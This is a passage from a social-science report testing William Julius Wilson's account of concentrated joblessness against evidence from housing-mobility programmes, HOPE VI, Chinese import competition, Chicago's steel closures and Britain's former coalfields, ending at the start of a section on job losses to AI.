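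Wilson described a similar spiral in *When Work Disappears*. In his account, some Black men became bitter about their prospects and treatment at work, which helped convince employers that inner-city men were bad workers. Employers then turned away even applicants who were not bitter. Removing one obstacle in such a spiral could weaken others. If employers began to act on Black workers' recommendations, for example, those workers would have more reason to make them.

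Wilson's third step holds in a narrower form. Most residents had contact with working people, and the measured shortage of employed friends seems too small to explain the scale of joblessness in Chicago's poorest districts. There is stronger evidence that residents struggled to get recommendations that employers would act on. Getting one depended on how secure their contacts' jobs were and how employers saw Black workers, as well as on how many working people lived nearby.

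Klinenberg objected that the word "isolation" makes this problem sound like a trait of the residents, when firms and institutions outside the neighbourhood help to create it. The objection matters in practice because residents may already know working people whose recommendations carry little weight. In that case, bringing more working families into the neighbourhood will help only if the newcomers are willing to vouch for their neighbours and employers listen to them.

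## What changes when poor families live among more working people?

Most residents of Chicago's poorest districts knew someone with a job, but their contacts seldom got them hired. Neighbours with steadier work might help them more, or might remain strangers. Researchers have tested this by following families whose neighbours changed, either because the family moved or because other people moved in, and have found very different results for adults and children.

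### Moving families out of poor neighbourhoods

The first large programme grew out of a lawsuit. In 1966, Dorothy Gautreaux and other public housing tenants in Chicago sued the city's housing authority for confining Black tenants to Black neighbourhoods. From 1976 to 1998, the Gautreaux programme helped about 7,000 Black families rent private homes, some in mainly white suburbs and others within the city.

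The sociologists James Rosenbaum and Susan Popkin surveyed 332 adults who had moved. Of those who moved to the suburbs, 64% had a job afterwards, compared with 51% of those who moved within the city. However, 64% of the suburban group had also been working before they moved. The gap was mainly due to a fall in employment in the city group, from 60% to 51%. Moving to the suburbs may have prevented a similar fall, but it did not increase the share of people in work.

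Even that conclusion is uncertain. Staff offered families a flat as one became available, and most accepted the first offer, so chance played a large part in who reached the suburbs. But families could refuse, and the programme turned away those with poor records as tenants. The survey may also have missed people who had moved back from the suburbs. Because the suburbs had more jobs as well as more working neighbours, either could explain a gain there.

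The evidence on Gautreaux children is stronger. Eric Chyn, Robert Collinson and Danielle Sandler (2025) traced them nearly four decades later and found that those placed in mainly white neighbourhoods had higher lifetime earnings.

Between 1994 and 1998, the Moving to Opportunity experiment enrolled about 4,600 families living in public housing in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York, and assigned them by lottery to three groups. One group received housing vouchers usable only in census tracts with poverty rates below 10%, along with help finding a home. A second group received ordinary vouchers, and a third received none.

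Researchers found no significant effect on adults' employment or earnings, either four to seven or ten to fifteen years after the lottery. The moves did reduce diabetes and severe obesity among adults.

This counts against the idea that working neighbours soon bring jobless adults into work. But only about half the families offered a low-poverty voucher used it, and many of those who did later moved again, often to poorer areas. The difference in neighbours was therefore smaller than the experiment's design suggests.

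Kristin Turney and colleagues (2006) interviewed 67 of the Baltimore participants to find out why adults' employment had not improved. Employed participants, whether or not they had been offered a voucher, worked mostly in shops and health care. They usually found these jobs through acquaintances with similar skills who worked in the same field. Families offered the low-poverty vouchers had more employed neighbours, but few of those neighbours worked in hospitals, nursing homes or shops, so they could not provide the referrals movers needed. Families in the control group found such referrals more easily. Bus routes also made it harder for movers to reach the main employers.

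The interviews cover only one city, but they show how a family can gain working neighbours and lose job contacts at the same time. A nursing assistant gets more help finding work from another nursing assistant than from an accountant next door.

Children did better if they moved young enough. Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz reported in 2016 that children whose families received a low-poverty voucher before they turned 13 later earned more than children in the control group. Chetty, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods*, give the difference as 17.6%. This average includes children whose families never used the voucher, so the gain for those who moved was larger. Teenagers gained nothing, and the estimates for them were slightly negative. Chetty, Hendren and Katz suggested that moving disrupted the teenagers' lives and that they had too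 little time to benefit from the new neighbourhood.

### Bringing better-off neighbours to public housing

HOPE VI, a federal programme, tried to change the neighbourhood around public housing. Between 1993 and 2010, it awarded grants to demolish 262 run-down public housing developments and replace them with lower buildings for people on a mix of incomes. The work cost $17 billion. The programme paid $6.2 billion and private developers paid most of the rest. On the rebuilt sites, 57% of homes are public housing, 30% are other affordable homes and 13% are let at market rents.

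Chetty and colleagues linked housing records to tax returns to track people who had lived in the rebuilt developments. They could not compare these developments with all others, because the government had chosen some of the worst to rebuild. But more than 40% of applicants never received funding, so many similar developments stayed as they were. The researchers estimated each development's chance of receiving a grant from its size and its tenants' race and income three years earlier. They then matched each rebuilt development with the five unfunded ones whose estimated chances were closest.

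Next, they compared how much each group changed. If average income rose by $7,000 in a rebuilt development and by $1,000 in its matches, they would credit the programme with $6,000. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme. The assumption is reasonable because adults' incomes in the two groups had moved in parallel in the ten years before the grants, and comparing the rebuilt sites with sites whose grant applications had failed gave similar results.

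| Group | Household income compared with similar developments |
|---|---|
| All adults living on the site | 45% higher after 15 years |
| Adults who lived in public housing there before the grant | No detectable change |
| Adults in public housing there after rebuilding | No detectable change |
| Children who moved into the rebuilt public housing | 16% higher at ages 29–30 |

Average income on the sites rose because better-off people moved in. A before-and-after comparison of the neighbourhoods would have made it look as if poor residents had become richer.

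Only 12% of the adults who had lived in a development before its grant were still in the neighbourhood five years later, so most of the original tenants never lived among the newcomers. Adults in the rebuilt public housing did live among them, so their result is the most relevant to Wilson. Their incomes grew no faster than those of tenants elsewhere. The estimate for the original tenants is consistent with a gain of up to 14%, so it does not rule out a modest benefit.

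At an event recorded in Brookings' *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods* (2026), the Harvard economists Chetty and Edward Glaeser disagreed about why adults had not gained. Chetty thought neighbourhoods matter most while people are still developing, because younger brains are more adaptable. Glaeser thought place matters to adults too, but the place that counts is where they spend the day. An adult who sleeps in a mixed-income development and works elsewhere may hardly know the neighbours. Former colleagues strongly influence where people find work, which fits Glaeser's view.

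### How much did the children gain?

Children who moved into rebuilt public housing spent an average of about five years of their childhood there. At ages 29 to 30, they had household incomes about $3,600 a year higher than those of children from the matched developments. They were also 17% more likely to have attended college, and the boys were 20% less likely to be in prison or jail.

Some rebuilt developments screened tenants more strictly, so the children who lived there might have done better anywhere. Chetty and colleagues therefore compared children who moved into the same development in the same year but stayed for different lengths of time. Each extra year in rebuilt housing, compared with a year in a matched development, raised household income in adulthood by 2.77%. The result was much the same when they compared siblings, who spent different amounts of time there because they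 were different ages when the family moved in, so differences between families cannot easily explain the gain.

The study's most striking figure is a 50% higher income for a child who grows up in rebuilt housing from birth, calculated by multiplying 2.77% per year by 18 years. No child in the study lived in rebuilt housing from birth, because the youngest were born in 1990 and the first grants came in 1993. The calculation also gives every year the same effect, but a year between the ages of 12 and 17 had more than twice the effect of an earlier one. Adding up the separate estimates for younger and older children gives a total about a sixth smaller.

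The large effect on adolescents seems to conflict with Moving to Opportunity, where teenagers gained nothing, but the two studies make different comparisons. In Moving to Opportunity, the vouchers caused extra moves, and the disruption could cancel out some of the benefit. The HOPE VI study compared children who had all moved into public housing, so both groups had to settle into a new home. The large effect also fits poorly with Chetty's explanation that younger brains are more adaptable, and better with an explanation based on friends, who matter a great deal to adolescents.

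### Did the children get to know people outside?

Chetty and colleagues found signs that residents of rebuilt public housing had more contact with people living within a mile of the developments. In the 2020 census, 13.4% of young adults who had grown up in rebuilt developments and lived with someone else shared a home with a person raised in the surrounding area, compared with 8.1% of those from matched developments. In mobile phone records from 2019, residents of rebuilt developments spent 35% more time in the surrounding area. The share of high-income people among the Facebook friends of low-income pupils at nearby high schools was 1.67 percentage points higher.

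Glaeser noted that phone records cover people under 16 poorly, so the extra time outside was probably spent largely by adults. If so, adults were getting out more but still not earning more.

Children gained most where their likely friends, meaning young people of the same age, sex and race living within a mile, came from better-off families. Where these peers went on to have the lowest incomes, the programme had no effect on the children in public housing, even though they had new homes. Demolishing part of a development without rebuilding it also did nothing for the children who grew up there. Better buildings and a lower density of poor households therefore cannot explain the gains by themselves.

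Earlier research had linked friendships across income lines to children's prospects. In 2022, Chetty and other researchers used Facebook data on 72 million Americans to measure how many high-income friends low-income people had. Poor children grew up to earn more in places where such friendships were common, and this measure predicted their prospects better than other measures of community life. A lack of richer people nearby explained only about half of the shortage of such friendships. The other half arose because people tended to befriend their own class even when they had the chance to meet others.

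A correlation across places could have other causes, so a later study compared successive year groups at the same high schools, where the share of pupils from high-income families varies from year to year. It estimated that a one-percentage-point rise in the share of a child's friends who come from such families raises the child's adult income by 0.3 percentiles.

Chetty and colleagues used that estimate to ask whether friendships could account for the whole gain from HOPE VI:

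1. Children who moved in ten years after the grant gained 3.45 percentiles. To produce that gain, their share of high-income friends would have had to rise by 3.45 ÷ 0.30, or 11.5 points.
2. Children in public housing were only 8% of pupils at nearby schools, so a rise of 11.5 points among them would raise the school average by 0.08 × 11.5, or 0.92 points.
3. The actual rise was 1.67 points, so these children would have had to account for 55% of it.

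That is possible, because the programme changed these children's surroundings more than other pupils'. But Facebook data do not identify who lived in public housing, so nobody has observed the 11.5-point rise. The calculation shows that friendship could have been a large enough cause, and the results by peer income are better evidence that it was one.

### What did it cost, and who paid?

Rebuilding cost $168,200 in public money for each public housing home, or $310,800 including private investment. Chetty and colleagues estimate that for each year a family with an average number of children lives in a rebuilt home, the children's lifetime earnings rise by $24,900 in present value. Over ten years, these gains come to $218,800, which is more than the public cost but less than the total cost. If the gains last for 30 years, they reach $502,700, and higher tax payments repay more than half the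 public cost.

The main objection to HOPE VI is that it displaced the people it was meant to help. The new developments had fewer public housing units, and former tenants had no guaranteed right to return. By 2014, only 28% of the original households had returned. For those who left, demolition could also break up friendships and family support, including any job contacts they had.

Henry Cisneros, who ran the federal housing department when HOPE VI began, told the Brookings audience that it was mathematically impossible to bring everyone back once low-rise homes had replaced tower blocks. His explanation does not make up for the displacement. Chetty and colleagues argue more convincingly that many families would have left anyway, since tenants of the matched developments also moved often. They also found that children displaced by demolition later earned more than children from the matched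 developments, because many displaced families moved to better neighbourhoods.

The reply is weaker for displaced adults, who went through the disruption without any measurable gain in income. The researchers accept that their estimates leave out this disruption and the loss of affordable homes, so they do not show that the programme was worthwhile overall. The National Housing Law Project, which opposed HOPE VI in 2002, saw no strong evidence that living near higher-income residents would improve tenants' employment or education. Later evidence supports its doubts about adults' earnings but not its doubts about children.

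### When work disappears from a child's community

HOPE VI changed neighbours' incomes, but Wilson was concerned with whether neighbours worked. Chetty, Dobbie and colleagues tested his claim more directly in *Changing Opportunity* (2024; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2026). They linked tax and census records for 57 million Americans born between 1978 and 1992 and measured household income at age 27.

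Over those years, the prospects of poor white children worsened while those of poor Black children improved. The income gap between white and Black people raised in low-income families fell from $12,994 a year to $9,521. The gap between white people raised in high- and low-income families grew from $10,383 to $13,202.

Changes in the children's own families explain little of this. According to Leading on Opportunity's *FAQ Opportunity Insights' 'Changing Opportunity' Study* (2024), parents' education, wealth, occupation and marital status account for only 7% of the growth in the class gap and 10% of the fall in the racial gap. The trends also diverged among children who grew up in the same census tract, so the improvement of some neighbourhoods and the decline of others is not the whole explanation.

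The share of parents in work predicted changes in children's later incomes much better. Chetty and his co-authors calculated this share separately for each county, race and income level. Children's later incomes fell most in groups where parental employment had fallen most, and the relationship was almost identical for Black and white children. It also held among children whose own parents stayed in work, as Wilson's idea of concentration effects implies. Employment among low-income white parents had fallen relative to both low-income Black and high-income white parents, which explains almost all of the change in the two income gaps between their children.

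The measure of employment is crude. It counts parents as employed if they received any wages from an employer during the year, so a week's work is enough and self-employment does not count. The main analysis also measures parents' employment when the child is 27, well after childhood. Chetty and colleagues say measuring it at other times makes little difference, because employment varied mainly between parents of children born in different years.

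A weak local economy could also put parents out of work and later leave their children without jobs, even if growing up there had done no harm. To test this, the researchers studied children whose families moved. Those who moved before the age of eight to places where parental employment was rising did better as adults, while those who arrived between 13 and 17 gained much less. If only the job market mattered, age at arrival should have made little difference, so most of the benefit came from growing up there.

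A community with more working parents also collects more tax and may have better schools. To separate these effects from the influence of other people, the researchers compared children in adjacent school years. By chance, 85% of parents in one year group might have jobs, compared with 75% in the year below. Both groups share a head teacher, a school budget and a local economy, but children make most of their friends in their own year. Parental employment in either year should therefore affect a child about equally if money is the main cause, but employment among parents in the child's own year should matter most if the main cause is friends and their families.

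*Changing Opportunity* (2024), a summary from Chetty's research group, Opportunity Insights, reports that children were affected most by the employment of parents whose children were in the same year as them. They responded mainly to employment among parents of their own race. White children from low-income families were affected only by the employment of low-income white parents. White parents' employment affected Black children only where marriages between Black and white people were more common. These differences are hard to explain by money alone, since children in the same county share much of its economy.

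The comparison cannot show how families affect one another. A friend's working mother might encourage a child to stay at school, or might recommend the same child for a job ten years later. Pupils in the same year group can also affect one another without being friends. If fewer pupils have trouble at home, for example, a teacher has more time for the others.

It is also uncertain whether employment itself is the cause. Opportunity Insights treats it as a sign of a community's general condition and notes that marriage and death rates also predict children's prospects. In *Re-Centering Family Structure in Opportunity Insights’ Work on Intergenerational Mobility*, Winship and Icaza Díaz (2026) argue that the group's research underrates single parenthood. In the group's first national study, the share of families headed by single mothers had a correlation of −0.76 with poor children's chances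 of moving up, the strongest of any factor tested. Winship and Icaza Díaz point out that if single parenthood lowers parents' income, comparing children whose parents have the same income hides part of the harm.

The objection weakens any claim that employment alone drives the results, but it does not show that single parenthood drives them instead. As Winship and Icaza Díaz acknowledge, the two gaps changed by similar amounts among children of married and single parents. Children of married parents also had poorer prospects in places with many single mothers, which again suggests that the wider community matters. Wilson also thought that the loss of men's jobs had reduced marriage. If so, family structure would be one way joblessness harms children.

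### Adults' job contacts or childhood?

Wilson's fourth step claims that jobless adults keep one another out of work and that this also harms their children. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger. Several kinds of study, including one based on a lottery, have found that children do better when they grow up among people who are better off or more often in work.

Part of the harm to children comes well before they need a job contact. Chetty and colleagues found that college entrance test scores also followed changes in parental employment. Referrals can't raise test scores, so schooling, expectations or life at home must account for some of the effect. Contacts may still matter later. Chetty told the Brookings audience that many Americans get jobs through referrals, and a school friend from a working family could provide one at 25. Cisneros thought the explanation could be as simple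 as watching another family get up and go to work, which is close to what Wilson wrote about role models.

The results for adults in Moving to Opportunity and HOPE VI show that moving them to a better-off area, or bringing better-off people to them, is not enough to get them into work. This does not mean that job contacts are unimportant to them. The programmes gave people new neighbours, whereas Wilson described people losing acquaintances they already had. Someone who loses a friend who could have recommended them for a job is worse off, and a stranger with a good job moving in next door does not replace that friend.

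Harm that begins in childhood also takes a long time to appear. The youngest people in *Changing Opportunity* were born in 1992, and the tax records could not show what had happened to them until 2019.

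## Did other places that lost their industries follow the same course?

Wilson studied Black neighbourhoods in large, segregated cities. Many American factory towns and British mining villages, where most residents were white, also lost their main employers. If job loss alone sets off the sequence Wilson described, better-off residents should have left these places too, and those who stayed should have lost job contacts and remained jobless.

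### Comparing places hit by Chinese imports

China's exports surged in the 1990s and 2000s, and American makers of furniture, clothing, toys and electronics lost customers. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2011) studied what happened to the places where these manufacturers had factories by comparing commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most residents both live and work.

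Autor and colleagues treated each zone as a small economy whose exposure to imports depended on what it made. In later versions of the method, the measure is:

exposure = sum, over all industries, of (industry's share of local jobs × growth in Chinese imports as a share of US spending on that industry's goods)

Suppose two zones each have 20% of their jobs in factories. The first zone's factory jobs are split evenly between furniture and food, while the second's are all in food. If Chinese imports grow by 20% of American spending on furniture but only 1% of spending on food, the first zone's exposure is 0.10 × 20 + 0.10 × 1, or 2.1. The second zone's is 0.20 × 1, or 0.2. If employment then falls more in the first zone than in the second, imports are a likely reason, since both zones started with the same share of factory jobs.

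Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more furniture, which would help local factories too. The economists therefore predicted each zone's exposure from China's exports to other rich countries, because those exports depend on Chinese production and not on American shoppers. Their method compares heavily exposed places with others, but does not measure how many jobs the whole country lost.

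Between 1990 and 2007, US local labour markets more exposed to Chinese imports had higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labour force. These imports explained about a quarter of the national fall in manufacturing employment. The published version of *The China Syndrome* (2013) adds that payments for unemployment, disability, retirement and health care rose sharply in the more exposed areas.

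Import competition stopped growing around 2010, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that the zones exposed to it still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019. Economists had expected workers to move to places with better opportunities, but Bertrand (2021), in *Comments and Discussion*, noted that this had largely not happened.

The size of the effect is disputed. *You Autor Know*, from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argues that correcting problems in the early studies tends to cut their estimates by more than half. One of its criticisms is that those studies combined the 1990s with the main surge in imports after 2000. Studies that start in 2000 avoid this.

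### Jobs returned, but mostly for other people

A place can recover without its original workers recovering. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used employment records from 43 states to follow both places and workers between 2000 and 2019. The table shows how a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average differed from an average zone. Job figures are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

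| Effect of greater exposure | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.84 | −1.38 |
| Other jobs | +0.52 | +3.49 |
| All jobs | −0.32 | +2.11 |
| Share of working-age people with a job (percentage points) | −1.36 | −0.98 |

By 2019, exposed zones had gained more jobs than they had lost, but their working-age populations had grown even faster, so the share of people in work remained lower. The effect on that share is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 2.1 percentage points to a rise of 0.2.

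More than half the new jobs were in health and education, and many of the rest were in shops and restaurants. Most went to people who were under 18 or not working in 2000, including immigrants taking their first American job. Workers leaving local manufacturing accounted for only about 6% of the growth in non-manufacturing jobs.

Autor and colleagues also tracked the people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 and were still of working age in 2019. The table shows how the same difference in exposure changed the share of these people in each kind of work.

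| Situation in 2019 | Change in share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing job in the same zone | −1.19 |
| Other job in the same zone | +2.49 |
| Any job in another zone | −1.63 |
| Any job at all | −0.33 |

For most of the original workers, the lasting harm was a worse job rather than joblessness. Their employment rate was nearly a percentage point lower in 2010 but had mostly caught up by 2019, while their pay had not. People who had started in the bottom or middle third of earners became less likely to reach the top third, and more of those in the middle fell to the bottom.

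More than half of the fall in manufacturing jobs by 2019 came from fewer young people taking factory jobs as they reached working age. An industry can therefore shrink for years mainly by not hiring its workers' children. Parents who still work at the factory can then do little to help their children get jobs there, because it has few openings.

A commuting zone may contain hundreds of neighbourhoods, so an effect of about one percentage point across a zone could include local losses as large as the 19-point rise in joblessness that Quillian found among men in low-income Black neighbourhoods. In a zone with 500,000 working-age adults, a one-point fall in the employment rate means 5,000 fewer people in work. If all 5,000 lived in neighbourhoods with a combined 25,000 working-age adults, the employment rate there would fall by 20 points. Zone-wide averages do not show whether losses were concentrated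 in this way.

They also cannot test Wilson's third step. The records show where people worked and what they earned, but not whom they knew.

### Who leaves and who stays?

Wilson's second step fits these zones only in part. Greater exposure made workers less likely to take jobs elsewhere and discouraged workers in other zones from moving in. By 2019, the outflow of workers had fallen by 0.29% of the initial working-age population and the inflow by 0.58%.

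Among workers in the lowest-paid third of jobs, however, the outflow fell by 0.63%. Since this is more than the total fall, better-paid workers must have become more likely to leave. Low-paid workers made up a growing share of those who stayed, as Wilson would expect. The population aged 18 to 24 also shrank by 1–2% in the first five or six years. But it then recovered, and by 2019 exposed zones had gained many more employed graduates than other zones. The Chicago districts Wilson described had no such inflow.

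White workers became less likely to leave exposed zones, while Black, Hispanic and other non-white workers, taken together, became more likely to leave. *Trading Places* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) found that the number of immigrants at first fell by a larger proportion than the number of people born in the United States. This did little to reduce competition for jobs, because relatively few immigrants had settled in these factory regions. The immigrant response faded over time, and after 2010 new immigrants were one of the main sources of additional workers.

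Why did so few people leave? In their review of earlier research, Autor and colleagues list three possible reasons:

- Family and friends, or a lack of money, keep people where they are. Koenen and Johnston (2024) and Zabek (2024) support this explanation, and Zabek found that manufacturing regions have unusually many residents who were born in the same state.
- Housing becomes cheaper when a local economy declines, and benefits replace some lost income, so staying costs less.
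- The places people would normally move to may have lost jobs to imports as well.

The 2025 study could not establish which factor mattered most. Family ties, one of the possibilities, can help a jobless person by providing childcare, a spare room and news of local vacancies, but they can also be a reason to stay where few employers are hiring.

Researchers who have studied other job losses disagree about who moves away. Bound and Holzer (2000) found that people with little schooling seldom left after a downturn, and other studies show that graduates move more in response to local conditions. But Foote and colleagues (2019), who studied mass layoffs, and Black and colleagues (2005), who studied the rise and fall of coal mining, found that less-educated workers did move. Time may explain some of the disagreement. Many cities in the Midwest and Northeast that lost industry after 1960 eventually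 lost much of their population, though often only decades after the decline began.

### Black and white workers after factories closed

*Torn Apart?* (2018), by the economist Eric Gould, compares American cities between 1960 and 2010. Where manufacturing declined more, Black residents had lower wages and employment, fewer of them married, and more of their children were poor or died young. White residents suffered many of the same effects to a lesser degree, so the gaps between Black and white Americans in wages, poverty, marriage and death rates widened.

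*Torn Apart?* supports Wilson by linking the loss of factory work to marriage and child poverty as well as to jobs, and by finding similar damage among white people. Manufacturing decline also widened the gaps between Black people with more and less schooling, which fits Wilson's emphasis on class.

Chinese imports had a similarly uneven effect. *Places versus people* compares higher and lower exposure to these imports. It estimates that by 2010 the higher exposure had reduced Black employment by 0.34% of the working-age population and white employment by 0.41%, although there were at least six times as many white workers. Only the estimate for Black workers is precise enough to distinguish from zero.

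Some writers attribute the gap to personal contacts. The Niskanen Center opinion article *Deindustrialization Isn't Just a White Working Class Problem* attributes white workers' easier recovery to "existing social networks and status". This is plausible, since white graduates of the Baltimore school Royster studied received introductions to employers much more often than Black graduates did. But hiring discrimination, or segregation that concentrated the losses, could produce the same gap, and Gould's comparison of cities does not separate these causes.

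### Southeast Chicago after the steel mills

The anthropologist Christine Walley studies Southeast Chicago, where workers of different races lost the same jobs. The area is part of the Calumet, a steelmaking region that extends into Indiana. Her paper *Robots as Symbols and Anxiety Over Work Loss* reports that the region lost close to 100,000 jobs as mills closed or shrank in the 1980s and 1990s. About a third of its steelworkers were white, a third Mexican American and a third African American. Workers of colour had only recently gained seniority in the mills and unions, and they lost the most. White workers were also badly hurt, but they did not face racial discrimination when they looked for new jobs and homes.

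Every mill in Southeast Chicago closed, and unemployment there once reached 40%. The first mill closed in 1980, and 800 of its 2,400 workers died in the next eight years. Walley attributes many of these deaths to stress-related illness, but we cannot tell how many the closure caused without figures for similar workers whose mill stayed open.

The closures were not inevitable. The historian Steven High found that Canada faced similar pressures in the 1980s but did not close a single steel or car plant, partly because its government made companies reinvest profits and pay for shutdowns.

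The jobs that followed were fewer and worse. Many of the remaining firms handle scrap or bulk materials, employ 20 to 50 people, and use part-time or temporary workers. A soap factory that opened in 2015 with generous public incentives hired only 100 people. Across the state line, U.S. Steel's Gary Works had cut its workforce from 30,000 to 5,000 by the early 2000s, yet it still makes about as much steel. Government jobs are the main source of secure work in Southeast Chicago. Many residents have moved in with relatives to save money, and some join the military because it will pay for college.

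Walley comes closer to describing what happened to people's contacts than the studies of imports do. Former steelworkers told her that their colleagues had been like family, and one woman said they would still do anything for each other. The mills had brought together people who might otherwise never have met, so closing them removed a place where workers made and kept contacts. Walley also argues that families with less money can do less to help others in their networks. A typical household might include a laid-off steelworker who now drives for a ride-sharing company, a spouse in low-paid care work and children working in shops or fast food.

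This resembles Wilson's third step, except that these families' contacts may have jobs and still know only of insecure, low-paid work. Walley's evidence comes from interviews and long acquaintance with the area. She does not count residents' job contacts before and after the closures, or show how many people failed to find work because they lacked such contacts.

### Joblessness recorded as sickness

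In 1980, Britain's coal industry still employed 237,000 people. It collapsed after miners lost a year-long strike against pit closures in 1984–85, and the last large deep mine closed in 2015. Many pit villages had been built for a single colliery and had almost no other employers.

Christina Beatty and Steve Fothergill, researchers at Sheffield Hallam University, found that the closures raised official unemployment less than one would expect. Instead, large numbers of men left the labour market and claimed incapacity benefits, which support people whose health prevents them from working. The effect then spread in three stages:

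1. Many miners with health problems claimed these benefits after losing their jobs.
2. Other former miners competed for the remaining local jobs, and people in poorer health who had never worked in mining lost out.
3. Competition later pushed more women out of work and onto the same benefits.

Joblessness could therefore outlast the miners' working lives. *The State of the Coalfields 2024* (Fothergill, Gore and Leather, 2024) reports that nearly all the former miners have now reached pension age, yet 11.3% of working-age adults in the former coalfields claim incapacity benefits, compared with 8.1% across Great Britain.

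The official unemployment rate hides this, as it did in Wilson's Chicago. In 2023, it was 3.7% in the coalfields and 3.8% nationally. But excluding students, only 77.4% of working-age adults in the coalfields had a job, compared with 80.2% nationally. The coalfields would need another 90,000 residents in work to close the gap.

Sheffield Hallam researchers also estimate "hidden unemployment", meaning people on incapacity benefits who would probably have jobs if work were plentiful. They compare claims in each area with claims in the most prosperous parts of Britain, after allowing for differences in health. Adding these people raises the coalfields' unemployment rate to 7.3%, compared with 5.8% nationally. The result depends on how well the researchers allow for health, and most of these people are not looking for work.

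Competition for scarce jobs can explain this history even if residents never lost their contacts. A man with a bad back may know plenty of working people and still lose out to a fitter applicant. A shortage of contacts could also have made it harder to find work, but *The State of the Coalfields 2024* contains no information on whom residents know or how they look for work.

### Leaving the coalfields

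Young and well-qualified people have left, much as Wilson described. Among working-age residents, 34% have degree-level qualifications, compared with 44% nationally. Poor schooling does not seem to be the main reason for this gap. In Barnsley, for example, pupils' average score in the exams they take at 16 was 43.9 in 2023, compared with 46.4 for England, and the share of 16- and 17-year-olds outside education and work was almost the same as elsewhere.

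Fothergill and colleagues conclude that young people leave for university and then stay away because graduate jobs are elsewhere. They infer this from the qualifications of the people who remain, and did not follow those who left. In Wilson's Chicago, established working families moved across town, whereas a coalfield may lose its future teachers and managers while most of its working families stay.

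The school results also count against a simple version of Wilson's fourth step. If growing up among jobless adults had badly damaged a generation's prospects, one might expect much lower scores and many more teenagers with nothing to do. But these figures cover whole local authorities, including prosperous areas, so serious problems in particular villages could go unnoticed.

### What regeneration achieved

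Governments and councils spent decades repairing the coalfields. They cleared most colliery sites, planted grass on the spoil heaps and built roads to villages that had been hard to reach. Employers then moved into some areas. The number of jobs in the coalfields rose by 220,000 between 2012 and 2022, although perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 of these came from a change in tax rules that turned some self-employed people into employees.

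Nearly 30% of the growth was in warehousing, often on old colliery land near motorways. Warehouses and wholesalers now employ about 176,000 people in the coalfields. Yorkshire gained most, while South Wales, far from the centre of the motorway network, gained none. The coalfields still have only 57 jobs for every 100 working-age residents, compared with 75 nationally. Many residents commute to nearby cities.

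As in the American zones, new jobs did not necessarily go to people who had lost out. In England and Wales, the number of working-age coalfield residents born abroad rose by 104,000 between 2011 and 2021, equal to about half the growth in jobs over a similar period. Fothergill and colleagues argue that many local people, especially older ones in poor health, avoided warehouse work because it was hard and badly paid, so employers hired young migrants. They do not examine how the warehouses recruit, so local people's lack of contacts there could also have contributed.

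Recovery varied from place to place, as the figures for four pit villages show. They are percentages of people aged 16 to 64, mostly from the 2021 census.

| | Grimethorpe | Easington | Maerdy | Aylesham | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colliery closed | 1993 | 1991 | 1990 | 1987 | |
| Have a job | 65 | 68 | 53 | 76 | 71 |
| Out of the labour force through long-term sickness or disability | 13 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 5 |
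| Claim out-of-work benefits | 23 | 27 | 38 | 14 | 13 |

Grimethorpe, in Yorkshire, received new roads and industrial estates, including one on the pit site. Aylesham, in Kent, has done much better, even though it has one of the few unrestored colliery sites in Britain. It had well-regarded community projects and new business units, but Fothergill and colleagues give more weight to the small size of the Kent coalfield, where there were still jobs in neighbouring towns. In Yorkshire, Durham and South Wales, one town after another lost its pit, so there were few jobs nearby.

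Some of Aylesham's improvement may also reflect a change in who lives there. Fothergill and colleagues think new housing brought better-off people into Kent and several other small coalfields, which improved the averages without necessarily helping the original residents. The HOPE VI study found the same problem with judging a programme by a neighbourhood's average income.

There is little evidence on what individual regeneration programmes achieved. Coalfields Regeneration Trust (2024), a charity that funds local projects and builds small industrial units, reports that more than 68,000 people benefited directly from its activities in a year, but this figure does not measure how many found work as a result. In 2019, the Trust reported that 42% of coalfield residents lived in Britain's most deprived 30% of areas, a share that had changed little in five years. Between 2018 and 2023, the coalfields'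 employment rate, excluding students, rose by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.5 nationally. Regeneration repaired the land and helped to attract employers, but these figures do not show residents catching up with the rest of the country.

### Which of Wilson's steps recur?

Joblessness can last after an industry leaves even without racial segregation. The coalfields show this most clearly, while the 2019 evidence from the American zones is weaker. Better-off or better-qualified people also tend to leave. Graduates left the coalfields, and higher earners left the American zones, though graduates later moved in there.

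Segregation makes joblessness more concentrated. The share of people in work in the coalfields is about 3 percentage points below the national average, while in Chicago's poorest districts in 1990 it was 22 points below the citywide figure. Fothergill and colleagues note that poor and better-off people live less separately in the coalfields than in many cities, so hardship is spread more evenly. Isolation can have much the same effect as segregation in a village where almost everyone depended on one employer. In Maerdy, 53% of working-age people have jobs, close to the 56% of men in low-income Black American neighbourhoods in 1990, though the Maerdy figure also includes women.

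Race also affects what happens to people after they lose work. White steelworkers and miners might lack contacts, but they did not face employers' discrimination against Black workers. Wilson's account of the inner city combined the loss of industry with this discrimination, so its worst outcomes may not recur where workers face only the loss of industry.

The loss of job contacts is the least tested step in Wilson's account. The studies of Chinese imports and the coalfields did not measure it, Walley describes it but gives no figures, and the Niskanen article only asserts it. Lasting joblessness does not show that residents lost contacts, since poor health, a shortage of vacancies and competition from newcomers could each keep them out of work. To test this step properly, researchers would record whom people knew before a major employer closed, ask them again several years later, and compare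 them with people in a similar town whose employer had stayed.

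## Where is AI displacing work, and whose jobs are at risk?

Jobs lost to AI are harder to count than jobs lost when a steel mill closes, because a company can leave posts unfilled without dismissing anyone, and one that does dismiss people may have several reasons. As of the end of 2026, American payroll records show firms hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no general collapse in employment.

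People often confuse four measures: what AI can do, how much of an occupation's work that covers (exposure), how many people and firms use it (adoption), and how many jobs have been lost. A high figure for one does not guarantee a high figure for the next. For example, an AI system may write letters well, and letters may take up half a clerk's day, but the clerk's employer may not have bought the software. Even if it has, the clerk may keep the job and do other work.

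### What AI can do, and what exposure scores miss

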